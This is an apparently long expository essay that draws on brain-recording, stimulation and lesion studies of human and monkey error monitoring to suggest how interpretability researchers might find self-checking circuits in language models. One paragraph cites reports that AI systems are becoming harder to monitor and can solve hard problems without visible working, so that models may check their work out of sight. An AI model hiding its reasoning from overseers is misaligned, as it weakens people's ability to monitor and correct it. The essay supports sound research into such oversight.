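# What brain-stimulation and lesion studies of error monitoring suggest for finding self-checking circuits in neural networks

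## What error monitoring is, in brains and in language models

Error monitoring is detecting one's own wrong responses without outside help. A typist who hits the wrong key often reaches for backspace before looking at the screen. In the 1960s the psychologist Patrick Rabbitt found that people in fast key-pressing tasks correct most of their mistakes even when the display doesn't mark them, as Vidal, Burle and Hasbroucq (2020) recount in *Errors and Action Monitoring*. In the early 1990s two laboratories recorded an electrical sign of this process from the scalp. Neuroscientists have since recorded from the frontal regions that seem to produce it, stimulated them, and tested patients with damage there.

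Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, now also ask whether any component of a language model registers that the model's own answer is wrong. Like neuroscientists, they can record activity, remove a part, or push activity in a chosen direction. How useful the neuroscientists' experimental designs are to them depends on what counts as monitoring, which is easier to define in humans.

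### One error in the flanker task

Much of the human evidence comes from the flanker task. *The medial frontal cortex, performance monitoring, cognitive control, and decision making* (Kirschner and Ullsperger, 2024) describes a version in which a central arrow appears with four others around it, and the participant presses a left or right key to match the central arrow's direction as quickly and correctly as possible. On congruent trials, the surrounding arrows point the same way as the central one. On incongruent trials, they point the other way, and people are slower and make more errors. The task is useful because it is very easy. Errors tend to be faster than correct responses, which suggests that the person pressed a key while still working out the right answer.

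Suppose the central arrow points right, the others point left, and the left thumb starts to move by mistake. The thumb muscle becomes active at least about 70 milliseconds before the key goes down. About 35 milliseconds after the muscle becomes active, while the key is still up, the voltage over the front midline of the scalp starts to turn negative. This change is called the *error-related negativity* (ERN, or Ne in some papers), and it peaks within about 100 milliseconds of the press. Background activity hides it on any single trial, so researchers align many error trials to the moment of the press and average them. Kirschner and Ullsperger give 12 error trials as the minimum for a reliable average.

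If the instructions allow it, the right thumb now presses too. In one experiment that Vidal and colleagues review, this correction came an average of 179 milliseconds after the error, whereas ordinary correct responses came 382 milliseconds after the stimulus appeared. The muscle takes 70 of those 179 milliseconds, so the corrective movement was under way about 110 milliseconds after the error. That is too fast for a new reaction to anything on the screen, so the signal must be internal.

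A slower, positive wave called the *error positivity* (Pe) follows at roughly 200 to 400 milliseconds, further back on the head. According to Kirschner, Humann and colleagues (2020), in *Neural and behavioral traces of error awareness*, the Pe appears only when people notice the error, whereas studies disagree about whether the ERN depends on noticing. The average correction comes before the Pe, so people may well repair many slips before they are aware of them, although the correction times and the Pe windows come from different experiments.

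Many studies of error awareness give participants a button to press only when they notice an error. Kirschner and colleagues warn that this can bias people towards not reporting. When it does, some of the errors counted as unnoticed were half noticed. Their own task had participants judge every response as right or wrong. The bias affects a person's *criterion*, how readily they report an error, rather than their *sensitivity*, how well they tell errors from correct answers. An intervention that reduces the number of reported errors may have changed only the criterion.

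After an error, people usually respond more slowly on the next trial, an effect called *post-error slowing*, but their accuracy sometimes falls too. Vidal and colleagues favour a two-part explanation in which the error first interrupts processing, much as any surprising event does, and a more cautious setting takes over later. Jentzsch and Dudschig, whose work they review, varied the gap before the next stimulus. People were slower and less accurate after a short gap, while after a long gap they were still somewhat slower but their accuracy tended to rise. Slowing alone is therefore poor evidence that an error signal did anything useful. The term *post-error adjustment* covers slowing, any gain in accuracy, and reduced interference from misleading arrows.

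The ERN is only weakly linked to these adjustments. *Updating the relationship of the Ne/ERN to task-related behavior* (LoTemplio, Lopes and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis in which people with larger ERNs slowed only a little more than others. The relation was stronger from trial to trial within the same person, and a study of 874 people also found this within-person relation.

Correct presses also produce a negative wave, usually a smaller one, called the *correct-response negativity* (CRN). For years researchers missed it in healthy people because larger waves from elsewhere in the brain covered it. Many define the ERN as the difference between error and correct trials, but Vidal, Burle and Hasbroucq (2022), in *On the Comparison Between the Nc/CRN and the Ne/ERN*, show that this difference can be zero for two different reasons. In schizophrenia, the ERN shrinks and the CRN grows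 until the two are equal, so the signal no longer distinguishes errors from correct responses. In Alzheimer's disease, neither wave appears. Asking participants to rate each response also made both waves larger without changing the difference between them.

### Performer, monitor and controller

Badre (2024), in *Cognitive Control*, retells two slips from a classic review. One person stopped just short of pouring tea into an open tomato can. Another poured juice into a coffee mug and noticed only on reaching the bottom. Psychologists infer from cases like these, where only some slips are caught in time, that whatever monitors behaviour is at some level separate from whatever produces it.

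We can distinguish three roles, which can fail separately. The *performer* turns arrows into a key press. The *monitor* registers whether the press was wrong. The *controller* changes behaviour as a result, by correcting the response or by demanding more evidence before the next one. Some patients with dysexecutive syndrome, a disorder of planning and control, seem to have a working monitor but a faulty controller. Kirschner and Ullsperger describe how these patients keep making errors even though they often know that the action they have chosen is incorrect.

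Suppose a magnetic pulse over the frontal cortex abolishes post-error slowing. The pulse may have disrupted the monitor, or it may have left the monitor intact and disabled the controller. It may also have changed the performer, so that people now make a different kind of error. This could abolish slowing because, as Hoffmann and Beste (2015) note in *A perspective on neural and cognitive mechanisms of error commission*, slowing follows impulsive slips but not errors from mental overload. Measuring slowing alone cannot distinguish these explanations. The experimenter also needs to measure accuracy and speed on the task itself, which reflect the performer, and the ERN, the Pe or error reports, which reflect the monitor. The goal is to find a *dissociation*, in which an intervention harms one function and spares another.

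The performer and the monitor are not fully separable, even in principle. If the monitor compares the press with the correct answer to the arrows, then blurring the arrows impairs both the performance and the monitoring.

Fast corrections may also occur without error detection. The right response may simply have been late, in which case the second press would have come whether or not anything had detected an error. LoTemplio and colleagues mention that people correct themselves even when the experimenter tells them not to, which fits this explanation fairly well. A quick correction therefore suggests that a monitor exists but doesn't prove it.

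### The frontal regions involved

The *medial frontal cortex* is the inner surface of the two frontal lobes, where they face each other across the midline of the brain. A long groove, the cingulate sulcus, runs along each side. The strip beneath it curves around the fibres that join the two hemispheres, and the front part of the strip is the *anterior cingulate cortex* (ACC). Manoach and Agam (2013), in *Neural markers of errors as endophenotypes in neuropsychiatric disorders*, split the ACC into a dorsal part, which serves motor and cognitive processing, and a rostral part further forward, which has close links to the amygdala and insula and seems to reflect how much an error matters to the person. The *pre-supplementary motor area* (pre-SMA), which helps prepare actions, lies above the cingulate region. Names vary between laboratories, and Kirschner and Ullsperger use "anterior midcingulate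 cortex" for what many papers call the dorsal ACC.

The *lateral prefrontal cortex* is on the outer side of the frontal lobe, and its activity carries information about the current task. In brain-imaging work that Badre describes, classifiers trained to identify the components of a task from this activity could still identify them in new combinations. Zendehrouh, Gharibzadeh and Towhidkhah (2014), in *The hypothetical cost-conflict monitor*, describe the usual division of labour, with the ACC as monitor and the lateral prefrontal cortex as controller. This is a decent first approximation, but it leaves out the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. On Badre's account, medial frontal activity during a difficult choice leads the basal ganglia to raise the amount of evidence needed for a response, which slows the person down.

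Many people have a second groove running parallel to the cingulate sulcus. Kirschner and Ullsperger report that activity in response to feedback occurs in this second groove if there is one, and in the cingulate sulcus otherwise. A stimulation coil aimed at an average coordinate will therefore reach different tissue in different people.

The source of the ERN is also still in dispute. Most estimates from scalp recordings place it in or near the dorsal ACC, and single neurons there and in the pre-SMA respond to errors. But many arrangements of sources could produce the same scalp pattern. Agam and colleagues combined electrical and magnetic recordings and traced the ERN to the posterior cingulate cortex, well behind the dorsal ACC region that was active in brain scans of the same people.

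### Three accounts of what the ERN computes

In the oldest account, the brain keeps a copy of the motor command it issues, called the *efference copy*, and continues processing the arrows until it works out which response they require. A comparator receives both and produces the ERN when they differ. LoTemplio and colleagues repeat an old objection: if the brain already has the right answer, why did it make the error? For the flanker task, a good reply is that the person pressed too early and the brain worked out the right answer a moment later. This reply fails for errors where the person never works out the right answer, and the theory should predict no ERN for those.

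The conflict account does without any representation of what is correct. Left and right responses are both partly active and inhibit each other, and *conflict* is the product of their activations weighted by the strength of the inhibition. For two responses,

$$C = w\,a_L\,a_R .$$

This example uses invented numbers and $w = 1$. Just before a correct right press on an incongruent trial, $a_L = 0.4$ and $a_R = 0.5$, so conflict is 0.20. After the press, $a_R$ rises to 0.9 and $a_L$ falls to 0.05, and conflict drops to about 0.05. On an error, the left response wins early, with $a_L = 0.8$ and $a_R = 0.2$, so conflict is 0.16. As the brain finishes processing the arrows, $a_R$ climbs to 0.7 while $a_L$ has only fallen to 0.7, and conflict jumps to 0.49. Conflict therefore peaks after the press, when the ERN occurs, and the system doesn't need to represent that an error was made.

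The third account makes the ERN a learning signal. The brain predicts how well things will go, and the signal is the outcome minus the prediction:

$$\delta = r - V .$$

Someone who is right on 90 per cent of trials expects $V = 0.9$. A correct press, with $r = 1$, gives $\delta = +0.1$, and an error, with $r = 0$, gives $\delta = -0.9$. On this theory, a drop in dopamine signals the negative $\delta$ to the ACC, where it releases neurons from inhibition, and their activity is the ERN. When errors are rarer, $V$ is higher and each error gives a more negative $\delta$, which explains why rarer errors evoke larger ERNs. The proposed dopamine mechanism is more doubtful, and Kirschner and Ullsperger object that the dopamine pathway to the frontal cortex lacks the temporal precision for such a fast signal.

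All three theories have trouble explaining the CRN. Vidal and colleagues argue that if it is just a small ERN, the mismatch account should not produce it, because a correct press involves no mismatch. The learning account should not produce it either. The conflict account allows conflict on correct trials, but that conflict should peak before the press, and the CRN comes too late. These objections do not apply if the CRN is a separate wave with its own origin, but one experiment counts against that. One hand gave 80 per cent of the responses, and when the rarely used hand was the correct one, the CRN grew, the ERN shrank slightly, and the difference between them was no longer significant. Later theories, in which the medial frontal cortex signals any unexpected outcome, good or bad, predict something like this. The reviews do not settle the dispute, and I am not confident enough to pick a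 theory.

### The parts of a language model, and how to disturb them

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes a probability for every possible next token. A sampling step outside the network picks one and appends it to the sequence, and the network runs again.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of often thousands of numbers, and processes it through a stack of *layers*. The vector that runs through the stack at each position is the *residual stream*. Layers add to it and do not replace it. Leaving out some rescaling, a typical layer does this to the vector $h$:

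$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h'' = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h').$$

The first addition comes from *attention heads*, which fetch information from earlier positions in the text. The second comes from the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one position at a time. Each *MLP neuron* responds to some pattern in the vector and adds a fixed direction in proportion to its response. After the last layer, the network converts the residual stream into a score for each token.

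Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. To look for units that each respond to one thing, researchers train a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, to approximate the residual stream as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The strength of each direction is a *latent*. A latent might be active on arithmetic or French, but these labels are the researchers' guesses.

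A language model might wrongly continue "17 + 25 =" with "43". To look for a signal of such errors, a researcher could collect thousands of right and wrong sums, save the residual stream at each answer, and train a *probe* to tell them apart. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from internal activity. Success would show that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. The ERN on its own has the same limitation.

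*Ablation* removes a component's contribution and is the counterpart of a lesion. The researcher can set the contribution to zero, to its average over many inputs, or to its value on another input. The choice matters because later layers may never have received a zero there, which alone may cause them to malfunction. *Activation patching* replaces one internal value with the value it takes on a different input. For example, a researcher could run the model on a text with the right sum and on a text with the wrong one, copy a single head's output from the first run into the second, and measure how much the model's output changes. No method in neuroscience is nearly as precise. *Steering* adds a chosen direction to the residual stream while the model runs. Its closest counterpart is microstimulation, in which an electrode passes a weak current into the brain.

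In a network, unlike in a brain, researchers can also run the same system on the same input with and without the disturbance. This comparison still does not show which of the three roles a component plays. Suppose that the model normally goes on to write that 43 is wrong, and that ablating an attention head stops it. The head may have registered the error, it may have helped to add the numbers, so that without it the model has no right answer to compare with 43, or it may only have helped to produce the words of the correction.

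Hoffmann and Beste separate slips, where the person did not do what they intended, from mistakes, where the person did not know the right answer. When a model gives a wrong birth date because the date never appeared in its training data, the error resembles a mistake, and the kind of comparison humans use to detect errors could not catch it.

### A language model can reread its answer

A key press in the flanker task leaves no visible record, but a language model's answer becomes part of its next input. Once "43" is in the sequence, every later position can attend to it as it does to the question. If the model then writes that 43 is wrong, it may have read the sum, worked it out again and reported the discrepancy, as it would with an answer someone else had written. Checking by ordinary reading can be very useful, but it is weak evidence for a monitor like the one inferred from the ERN.

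Sampling happens outside the network, so the activity that produced the answer contains the probabilities of 42 and 43 but no record of which one was sampled. A standard transformer has no separate efference copy, and the chosen answer reaches it only as a token in the text. Given the same sequence of tokens, it computes the same activity, apart from rounding, whether it sampled "43" itself or an experimenter typed it in. Human monitoring also responds to some errors made by other people. Kirschner and Ullsperger report an ERN-like wave when people watch someone else make an error, apparently only when that error affects what the observer must do.

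In people, speed is the main evidence that the error signal is internal. The nearest equivalent in a language model is the signal's position in the text. A signal present before the answer enters the text cannot come from rereading the answer, but it cannot be a detected mismatch with that answer either. At that point the network can have at most something like conflict, such as a close contest between 42 and 43, or a general expectation of failure. It can compare the answer with an expectation only once the answer's token is in the text. The experimenter must then show that the comparison uses an expectation formed earlier and not a fresh attempt at the sum. Experimenters can try to separate these two possibilities by planting errors in the text, or by disturbing internal activity while leaving the text unchanged.

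Internal checks matter now because several of the properties that let overseers keep track of AI systems are weakening, according to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) report *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that, in AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve problems without writing down any working that would take a strong mathematics-competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models, the figure was about 6 minutes. Models may therefore increasingly check their work where no one can read it, too.

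## Recording error signals in frontal cortex and in language models

Before researchers can disrupt an error-monitoring circuit, they need a candidate, which they usually find by recording activity and seeing what changes when the system makes an error. In brains, the best candidates came from recordings of single neurons in monkeys, and later from electrodes that surgeons had implanted in patients for medical reasons. In language models, candidates come from probes trained on the model's internal activations.

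### The stop-signal task in monkeys

*Production, Control, and Visual Guidance of Saccadic Eye Movements* (Schall, 2013) reviews a task in which a monkey must sometimes cancel a *saccade*, a quick jump of the eyes from one point to another. The monkey looks at a spot in the middle of a screen. The spot vanishes, a target appears elsewhere, and the monkey earns juice by looking at the target as quickly as it can. On a minority of trials, the spot comes back a moment later as a stop signal, and the monkey must keep its eyes still. If it makes the saccade anyway, it has made an error.

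Psychologists model such a trial as a race between a process that launches the saccade and one that cancels it. If the stop signal follows the target after a delay $d$, the saccade escapes when launching it takes less time than the delay plus the time needed to cancel:

$$P(\text{error}\mid d) = P(T_{\text{go}} < d + T_{\text{stop}}).$$

Nobody can observe the cancelling directly, but the formula gives its duration. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a monkey's median saccade takes 250 milliseconds without a stop signal, and that the monkey fails to stop half the time when the delay $d$ is 150 milliseconds. Then $d + T_{\text{stop}}$ equals the median, so cancelling takes 100 milliseconds.

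That duration lets the experimenter distinguish neurons that perform the task from neurons that monitor it by recording alone. A neuron that helps to hold the eyes still must change its firing before the 100 milliseconds are up. Neurons in the frontal eye field and in the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps to aim the eyes, change their firing in time. Almost no neurons do in the *supplementary eye field* (SEF), which belongs to the same group of frontal motor areas as the pre-SMA, so SEF signals on these trials come too late to have determined whether the eyes moved.

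Schall's laboratory described what these neurons do signal in the SEF (Stuphorn et al., 2000) and the ACC (Ito et al., 2003). Some neurons in both regions fired after escaped saccades. Others responded to reward. Some of these fired to both the juice and a tone that announced it, others to the juice alone, and some ACC neurons only to unexpected juice. A third group, found in the SEF but not in the ACC, fired when the monkey had cancelled a saccade after the commands to move and to stay had both been active. These look like conflict neurons. Neither what the monkey saw on the screen nor its eye movements explained the three patterns.

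Separate cells for errors and for conflict are awkward for the conflict account of the ERN, in which a single quantity represents both, but less so if the scalp wave sums the activity of several kinds of cell. Fu, Sajad and colleagues (2023) provide some evidence on this in *Neurophysiological mechanisms of error monitoring in human and non-human primates*. They report that the size of the monkey ERN varies with the firing of error neurons in the upper layers of the SEF, but not with the firing of deeper-layer error neurons or neurons that signal gained or lost rewards.

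A neuron can fire after errors without being part of a self-monitoring system. Michelet, Bioulac and colleagues (2009), in *Single Medial Prefrontal Neurons Cope with Error*, recorded 372 ACC neurons in two monkeys that had to touch a fruit's usual colour, such as yellow for a banana shown in red. Many neurons fired strongly after errors. But a black screen signalled each error half a second to a second after the movement ended, so the neurons may only have been responding to that feedback. The activity still seems to have been useful. After an error, the neurons' response to the next warning signal was about 19 per cent stronger than after a success, and the monkeys then erred on 24.2 per cent of trials instead of 28.7. In the stop-signal task, by contrast, error neurons fire before any sign of the outcome arrives.

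### Electrodes in human patients

Surgeons sometimes place electrodes deep in the frontal lobes of people with severe epilepsy to find where seizures start. While the electrodes are in, willing patients can do reaction-time tasks. The patients' illness may affect the results, and surgeons choose where to put the electrodes for medical reasons alone, but no other method gives comparable detail in humans.

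In 2014, Bonini and colleagues used such recordings, along with recordings of muscle activity, and found an error signal first in the *supplementary motor area* (SMA), just behind the pre-SMA, and then in the ACC. Fu and colleagues report that in sessions that covered both regions, the ACC signal occurred only after an SMA signal. They put the signal's peak in the human pre-SMA at about 100 milliseconds after a wrong press, and its peak in the part of the ACC below, which they call the midcingulate cortex, at about 130. In monkeys, the signal in the SEF precedes the one in the same cingulate region by a similar interval.

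They conclude that the upper region detects the error and then signals it to the ACC. The order of the two signals fits this, as does the finding that their sizes and latencies vary together from trial to trial. But a third structure that drives both regions, with a longer delay to the ACC, would produce the same pattern, and in the review's own account the thalamus sends both regions information about the chosen action. Silencing the upper region and checking whether the ACC signal disappears would help distinguish the two explanations, and Fu and colleagues propose an experiment of this kind.

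In 2019, Fu, Rutishauser and colleagues published the first recordings of single human neurons during self-detected errors. They recorded 1,171 neurons in 29 patients, 618 in the dorsal ACC and 553 in the pre-SMA. The patients did the Stroop task, in which a colour word such as "green" appears in red ink and the person must report the ink colour. They were wrong on about 7 per cent of trials and learned the outcome one second after pressing a button. The analysis used the firing in that second and left out sessions with fewer than seven errors. Of the remaining neurons, 134 of 399 in the ACC (34 per cent) and 198 of 431 in the pre-SMA (46 per cent) distinguished errors from correct responses. Most of these fired more after errors, and the rest fired less. The signal was strongest before the feedback and did not return after it. More than four-fifths of these error neurons did not respond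 to conflict.

Single neurons were poor guides to whether a trial was an error. The average error neuron had an *area under the ROC curve* (AUROC) of about 0.6. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen error trial scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Many neurons together do far better. In *The geometry of domain-general performance monitoring in the human medial frontal cortex* (2022), Fu and colleagues recorded more than 1,000 neurons in epilepsy patients during several tasks. The combined activity let them read out monitoring signals shared across tasks with over 90 per cent accuracy on single trials. Someone who searches a language model for an error signal one unit at a time could therefore miss a signal that is clear in the whole activation vector.

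### Why the signal must be internal

Corrections that begin about 110 milliseconds after a wrong key press come too soon to be reactions to the screen. Vidal and colleagues describe an even clearer case, the *partial error*, in which the wrong thumb twitches too weakly to press its key and the other thumb then gives the correct response. The twitch evokes a small error-related negativity (ERN) even though there is no wrong answer to see.

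Fu and colleagues note that a patient who had lost bodily feedback from movement still had a largely normal ERN, so the signal probably doesn't depend on feeling the thumb move. The most likely remaining source is the efference copy of the motor command.

An experiment with fast typists separated the internal record of an error from the visible result. The experimenters secretly corrected some typing errors on the screen and inserted others where the person had typed correctly. The typists took credit for the corrections and blame for the inserted errors, but they slowed down only after errors they had actually typed.

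The speed of corrections is ambiguous evidence of error monitoring, however. Badre points out that some corrections come too fast for the person to have programmed them after the wrong response, so they may only be correct responses that arrived late.

The single-neuron times also suggest that ACC error neurons respond too late to start the average correction, which is already under way in the muscle about 110 milliseconds after the press. In the 2019 recordings, the median pre-SMA error neuron began to distinguish errors from correct responses at 110 milliseconds, and the median ACC neuron at 165. A second method, which looked for the first change in firing on each trial, gave earlier times of about 50 milliseconds for the pre-SMA and 110 for the ACC. Even 110 milliseconds would be too late, because a command needs time to reach the thumb. The comparison is rough, since the correction times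 come from another experiment with a different task, but it suggests that the ACC signal serves later adjustments. In the 2019 recordings, the closer the link between a person's ACC error neurons and the local error wave, the more that person slowed on the next trial.

### A signal before the wrong token

In a language model, position in the text stands in for time, and it allows a stricter test. Suppose that a model asked for 17 + 25 gives "42" a probability of 0.6 and "43" a probability of 0.4, and that a researcher samples the answer a thousand times. About 400 answers will be wrong. But just before the answer, the text is the same in all thousand runs, so the internal activity is the same too, and any probe must give every run the same score. Counting ties as half,

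$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{wrong}} > s_{\text{right}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{wrong}} = s_{\text{right}}) = 0 + \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

No probe can beat guessing here, though one can still do well across different questions by learning which ones the model tends to get wrong. A signal recorded before the answer can therefore only forecast an error, not detect one. In people, by contrast, the ERN can start before the person presses the key, because the brain has already issued the command.

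The nearest counterpart of the ERN is a signal that occurs while the network processes the answer token, "43", before it writes anything else. The runs differ at this point, and a probe can in principle separate them. To show that the probe detects correctness rather than the token's identity, the researcher should train it on some sums and test it on others with different correct answers.

The argument changes for reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Two attempts at the same question soon differ, so a probe just before the final answer may do better than chance even among attempts at the same question. But the probe could be detecting an error already in the text, so for these models the strict test applies at the first wrong step.

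The typing experiment also has a direct counterpart in language models, in which the researcher replaces the sampled token with another before the network reads it. A standard transformer has no efference copy, so its only record of its output would be the replacement token, which corresponds to the text on the typists' screen.

### What a probe can read

A typical probe takes the residual stream $h$ at one layer and one position and computes

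$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w\cdot h + b)}},$$

where training chooses the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that $p$ is high for one class of cases and low for the other. Researchers fit one probe per layer and test each on cases it has not seen. What the result means depends on the classes. A probe for whether a statement in the text is true, or for whether a question describes an emergency, reads something about the input. To find a candidate monitor, the classes must be the model's own right and wrong answers.

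Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, trained the input kind and then looked for signs of the other. They gave language models 400 short medical cases labelled by physicians, of which 144 contained a hazard such as a severe allergic reaction or a dangerous drug combination. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model from 2024, wrote a free-text reply to each case, and the researchers used a keyword search to judge whether it had recognised a hazard. The model caught 65 of the 144 hazards, missed 79, and raised false alarms in 40 of the 256 harmless cases.

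The probes did much better. They read the residual stream, averaged over all input tokens, at each of the model's 28 layers. Their AUROC for telling hazards from harmless cases ranged from 0.954 at layer 3 to 0.982 at layer 23. Basu and colleagues treat the best AUROC as 98 per cent, subtract the model's 45 per cent hit rate, and describe the difference as a 53-percentage-point gap between the model's knowledge and its actions.

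That subtraction mixes two scales, because a hit rate depends on how readily the model calls a case urgent and an AUROC does not. For a fairer comparison, we can use the false-alarm rate to convert the hit rate to an AUROC. If we make the usual assumption that the evidence for hazard is normally distributed with equal spread in both classes, a hit rate of 45 per cent with 16 per cent false alarms corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.73. The gap is then about 25 points, which is still large.

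The mix of cases may explain some of what remains. A physician wrote 200 of them, and the other 200 were real patient messages. The physician's cases included 132 of the 144 hazards, while the real messages included 188 of the 256 harmless cases. A probe that could only tell the two sources apart would therefore reach an AUROC of 0.83. Training and testing within one source would avoid this problem. The high score at layer 3, where the network has done little beyond encoding the words, is another reason to compare the probe with a classifier that uses only the words.

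The scoring of the replies is also doubtful. The keyword search missed many replies that told the reader to contact the patient's doctor instead of addressing the patient. A better search raises the hit rate from 45 to 73 per cent, so about 40 of the 79 apparent misses were probably not misses.

This matters most for the result closest to error monitoring. Basu and colleagues subtracted the average layer 23 activity for missed hazards from the average for caught ones, and used the resulting direction to separate the two groups with an AUROC of 0.814. They infer that the model "knows that it knows". But if half of the misses were scoring failures, the direction may partly separate two ways of phrasing the advice. They also describe cross-validation for the hazard probes but not for this direction. If the same 144 cases were used to define and test the direction, 0.814 is too high. And since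 the activity comes from the input, the direction can at most predict a miss.

Nothing here compares the hazard information with the reply. A researcher could do so from outside the network by flagging each case where the probe detects a hazard but the model's reply is that all is well. Basu and colleagues suggest using a probe in this way to send cases to a human reviewer. This would not show whether the network contains a comparator of its own.

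### Reading an error and correcting it

Basu and colleagues also tried four methods of using the information to improve replies. In another model, Steerling-8B, whose computation passes through 33,732 named medical concepts, they changed the 20 concepts most relevant to each case. In Qwen, they held 20 hazard-related latents of a sparse autoencoder at the levels typical of caught hazards. They also added the caught-minus-missed direction to Qwen at layer 22, which they called activation patching, and at layer 23, which they called steering. The table gives the best result for each method, with random concepts, latents or directions as controls.

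| Intervention | Misses corrected | Hits lost | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting 20 hazard concepts to zero (Steerling-8B) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | 26 corrected, 29 lost |
| Holding 20 latents at a set level (Qwen, layer 14) | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 corrected, 0 lost |
| Adding the direction at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | none given |
| Adding the direction at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | at strength 5: 3 corrected, 9 lost |

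The concept intervention did no better than noise. The zeros in the second row are harder to interpret. Basu and colleagues propose that later layers compensated for the change, but the random control had no effect either, and an intervention that was too weak or never took effect would also produce zeros. To tell these explanations apart, they would need a positive control, such as a latent already known to change the replies.

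Adding the direction worked no better than adding a random direction at strength 1, but clearly better at strength 5. However, the counts come only from hazard cases. If adding the direction made the model call every case urgent, it would correct every miss and lose no hits. Only the false alarms among the harmless cases can show whether the model got better at telling hazards from harmless cases or just called more cases urgent.

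Even on the most favorable reading, three-quarters of the misses remained, although the direction came from the same cases it was supposed to fix. A probe can thus find information that the model makes little use of, or that an added direction cannot put to use. A good probe is therefore not enough to infer a working monitor. Nor is a failed intervention enough to rule one out, because a poorly chosen intervention can fail on a system that works.

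### What else differs between right and wrong trials

Errors tend to be rare and surprising, and to occur on hard trials and with unusually fast or slow responses. A signal that tracks any of these properties will therefore correlate with error.

*Difficulty* is the most obvious confound. In the 2019 Stroop recordings, 67 per cent of errors fell on trials where word and ink disagreed, so a neuron that responded to disagreement could be mistaken for an error neuron. The control is to compare right and wrong responses to the same kind of stimulus. As a group, the error neurons did not respond differently to the two kinds of stimulus when they appeared, or to errors on one kind and errors on the other, which counts against this explanation. The problem is worse for language models. If a model knows the birth dates of famous people but guesses those of obscure ones, a probe for correct answers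 may only have learned to recognise fame. Basu and colleagues' direction could similarly reflect how blatant a hazard is. Researchers can remove this confound by sampling many answers to each question and comparing the right and wrong answers to the same question.

Differences in response time can make a neuron appear to signal errors when it doesn't. In an experiment that Vidal and colleagues review, wrong responses came after 314 milliseconds on average and correct ones after 382. Suppose a neuron fires 20 times a second from the stimulus until the key press, then stops. In the half-second after the stimulus, it would fire about 6.3 times on errors and 7.6 times on correct trials, though it carries no information about correctness beyond the time of the press. To control for this, experimenters can align the activity to the press, select correct trials that were as fast as the errors, or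 include response time in the statistical model, as the 2019 study did. A language model uses the same number of layers for every token, so the closest equivalent to response time is the amount of text it writes before answering, which tends to be greater for hard questions. Experimenters should therefore compare right and wrong answers that follow workings of similar length, with the probe at the same place relative to the answer.

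How rare errors are affects comparisons between people as well as between trials. Schroder and Moser (2014), in *Improving the study of error monitoring with consideration of behavioral performance measures*, note that the ACC often responds less to each error when errors are more common. They discuss one study that found larger ERNs in people with depression, who also responded more slowly and tended to make fewer errors, and another that found smaller ERNs in people with internet addiction, who were faster and made more errors. Neither study ruled out that the difference in behaviour caused the difference in the brain signal. Schroder and Moser recommend choosing subgroups with equal speed and accuracy, or adjusting for both statistically. The stop-signal task addresses the problem more directly by adjusting the delay before the stop signal until the participant fails on about half of the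 stop trials, so that errors and successes are equally common. With a language model, a researcher can select questions that it answers correctly about half of the time. Otherwise, a useless probe could score well, since one that always predicts "right" is 95 per cent accurate on a model that errs on 5 per cent of questions.

*Surprise* is harder to remove, because an event can be common and still violate an expectation. According to some theories, the ERN is large only because errors are unexpected. To separate errors from surprise, an experimenter needs events that are surprising but not errors, such as juice that unexpectedly arrives or fails to arrive. Fu and colleagues report that, in monkeys, most error neurons in the SMA and pre-SMA do not respond to unexpected reward, whereas many in the cingulate region also respond when an expected reward fails to come. The SMA and pre-SMA neurons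 therefore distinguish errors from surprise better than the cingulate neurons do. When Fu and colleagues wrote, nobody had run this test on human neurons.

A language model's surprise at a token can be measured exactly from the probability it gave that token. Wrong tokens are on average less probable than right ones, so a unit that responds to any improbable token will look like an error detector. Comparing right and wrong answers that had the same probability controls for this, but it favours questions on which the model is least likely to have a firm right answer to check against. If the model gives "42" and "43" about 0.5 each, for example, the comparison matches difficulty, rarity and surprise, but neither answer is clearly preferred. Human slips in the flanker task differ because the person could easily have answered correctly. The counterpart in a model is a sampling accident, in which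 the network gives "42" a high probability but the sampler draws "43". Such an error is improbable by definition, so matching for probability would discard exactly the trials on which a monitor should respond. A better control for these slips is a correct answer in an unlikely form, such as "forty-two" where digits were much more probable. If "forty-two" and "43" were equally improbable, a surprise signal should respond to both alike, and an error signal only to "43".

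## Patients with frontal and cingulate lesions

Recordings show which neurons change their firing when people make errors, but not whether people need those neurons to notice the errors. Brain damage provides a more direct test. People who have lost the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC) mostly still notice their own mistakes, which would be unexpected if the ACC were the monitor. However, the scalp signal changes, and so do some of their reactions to errors.

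Suitable patients are scarce because strokes confined to the artery that supplies the ACC are rare. For *Lesions of anterior cingulate cortex disrupt an electrophysiological signature of goal completion in humans*, Oerlemans, Alejandro and colleagues (2026) recruited frontal stroke patients from three hospital departments, but only 17 of the 68 who finished the task had ACC damage. Most studies of error monitoring after such damage have tested fewer than ten patients.

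### Seven patients who still noticed their errors

The clearest case comes from Maier, Di Gregorio and colleagues (2015), in *Impaired rapid error monitoring but intact error signaling*. They tested seven men in whom a burst aneurysm (a weak bulge in an artery) had damaged the rostral ACC and the neighbouring ventromedial prefrontal cortex, on the lower inner side of the frontal lobe. Six had damage on both sides. They compared these men with seven healthy men and seven men who had damage outside the frontal lobes. The lesions in the two patient groups were similar in size (48 and 44 cubic centimetres on average), so brain damage in general is unlikely to explain a difference between them.

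Each man did 512 trials of the flanker task. Half a second after each key press, a question mark appeared, and he said "giusto" if he thought he had been right and "sbagliato" if he thought he had been wrong. Maier and colleagues measured the average voltage over the front midline from 10 milliseconds before the press to 90 milliseconds after it, which covers the error-related negativity (ERN). They used only incongruent trials because the men made hardly any errors on congruent ones.

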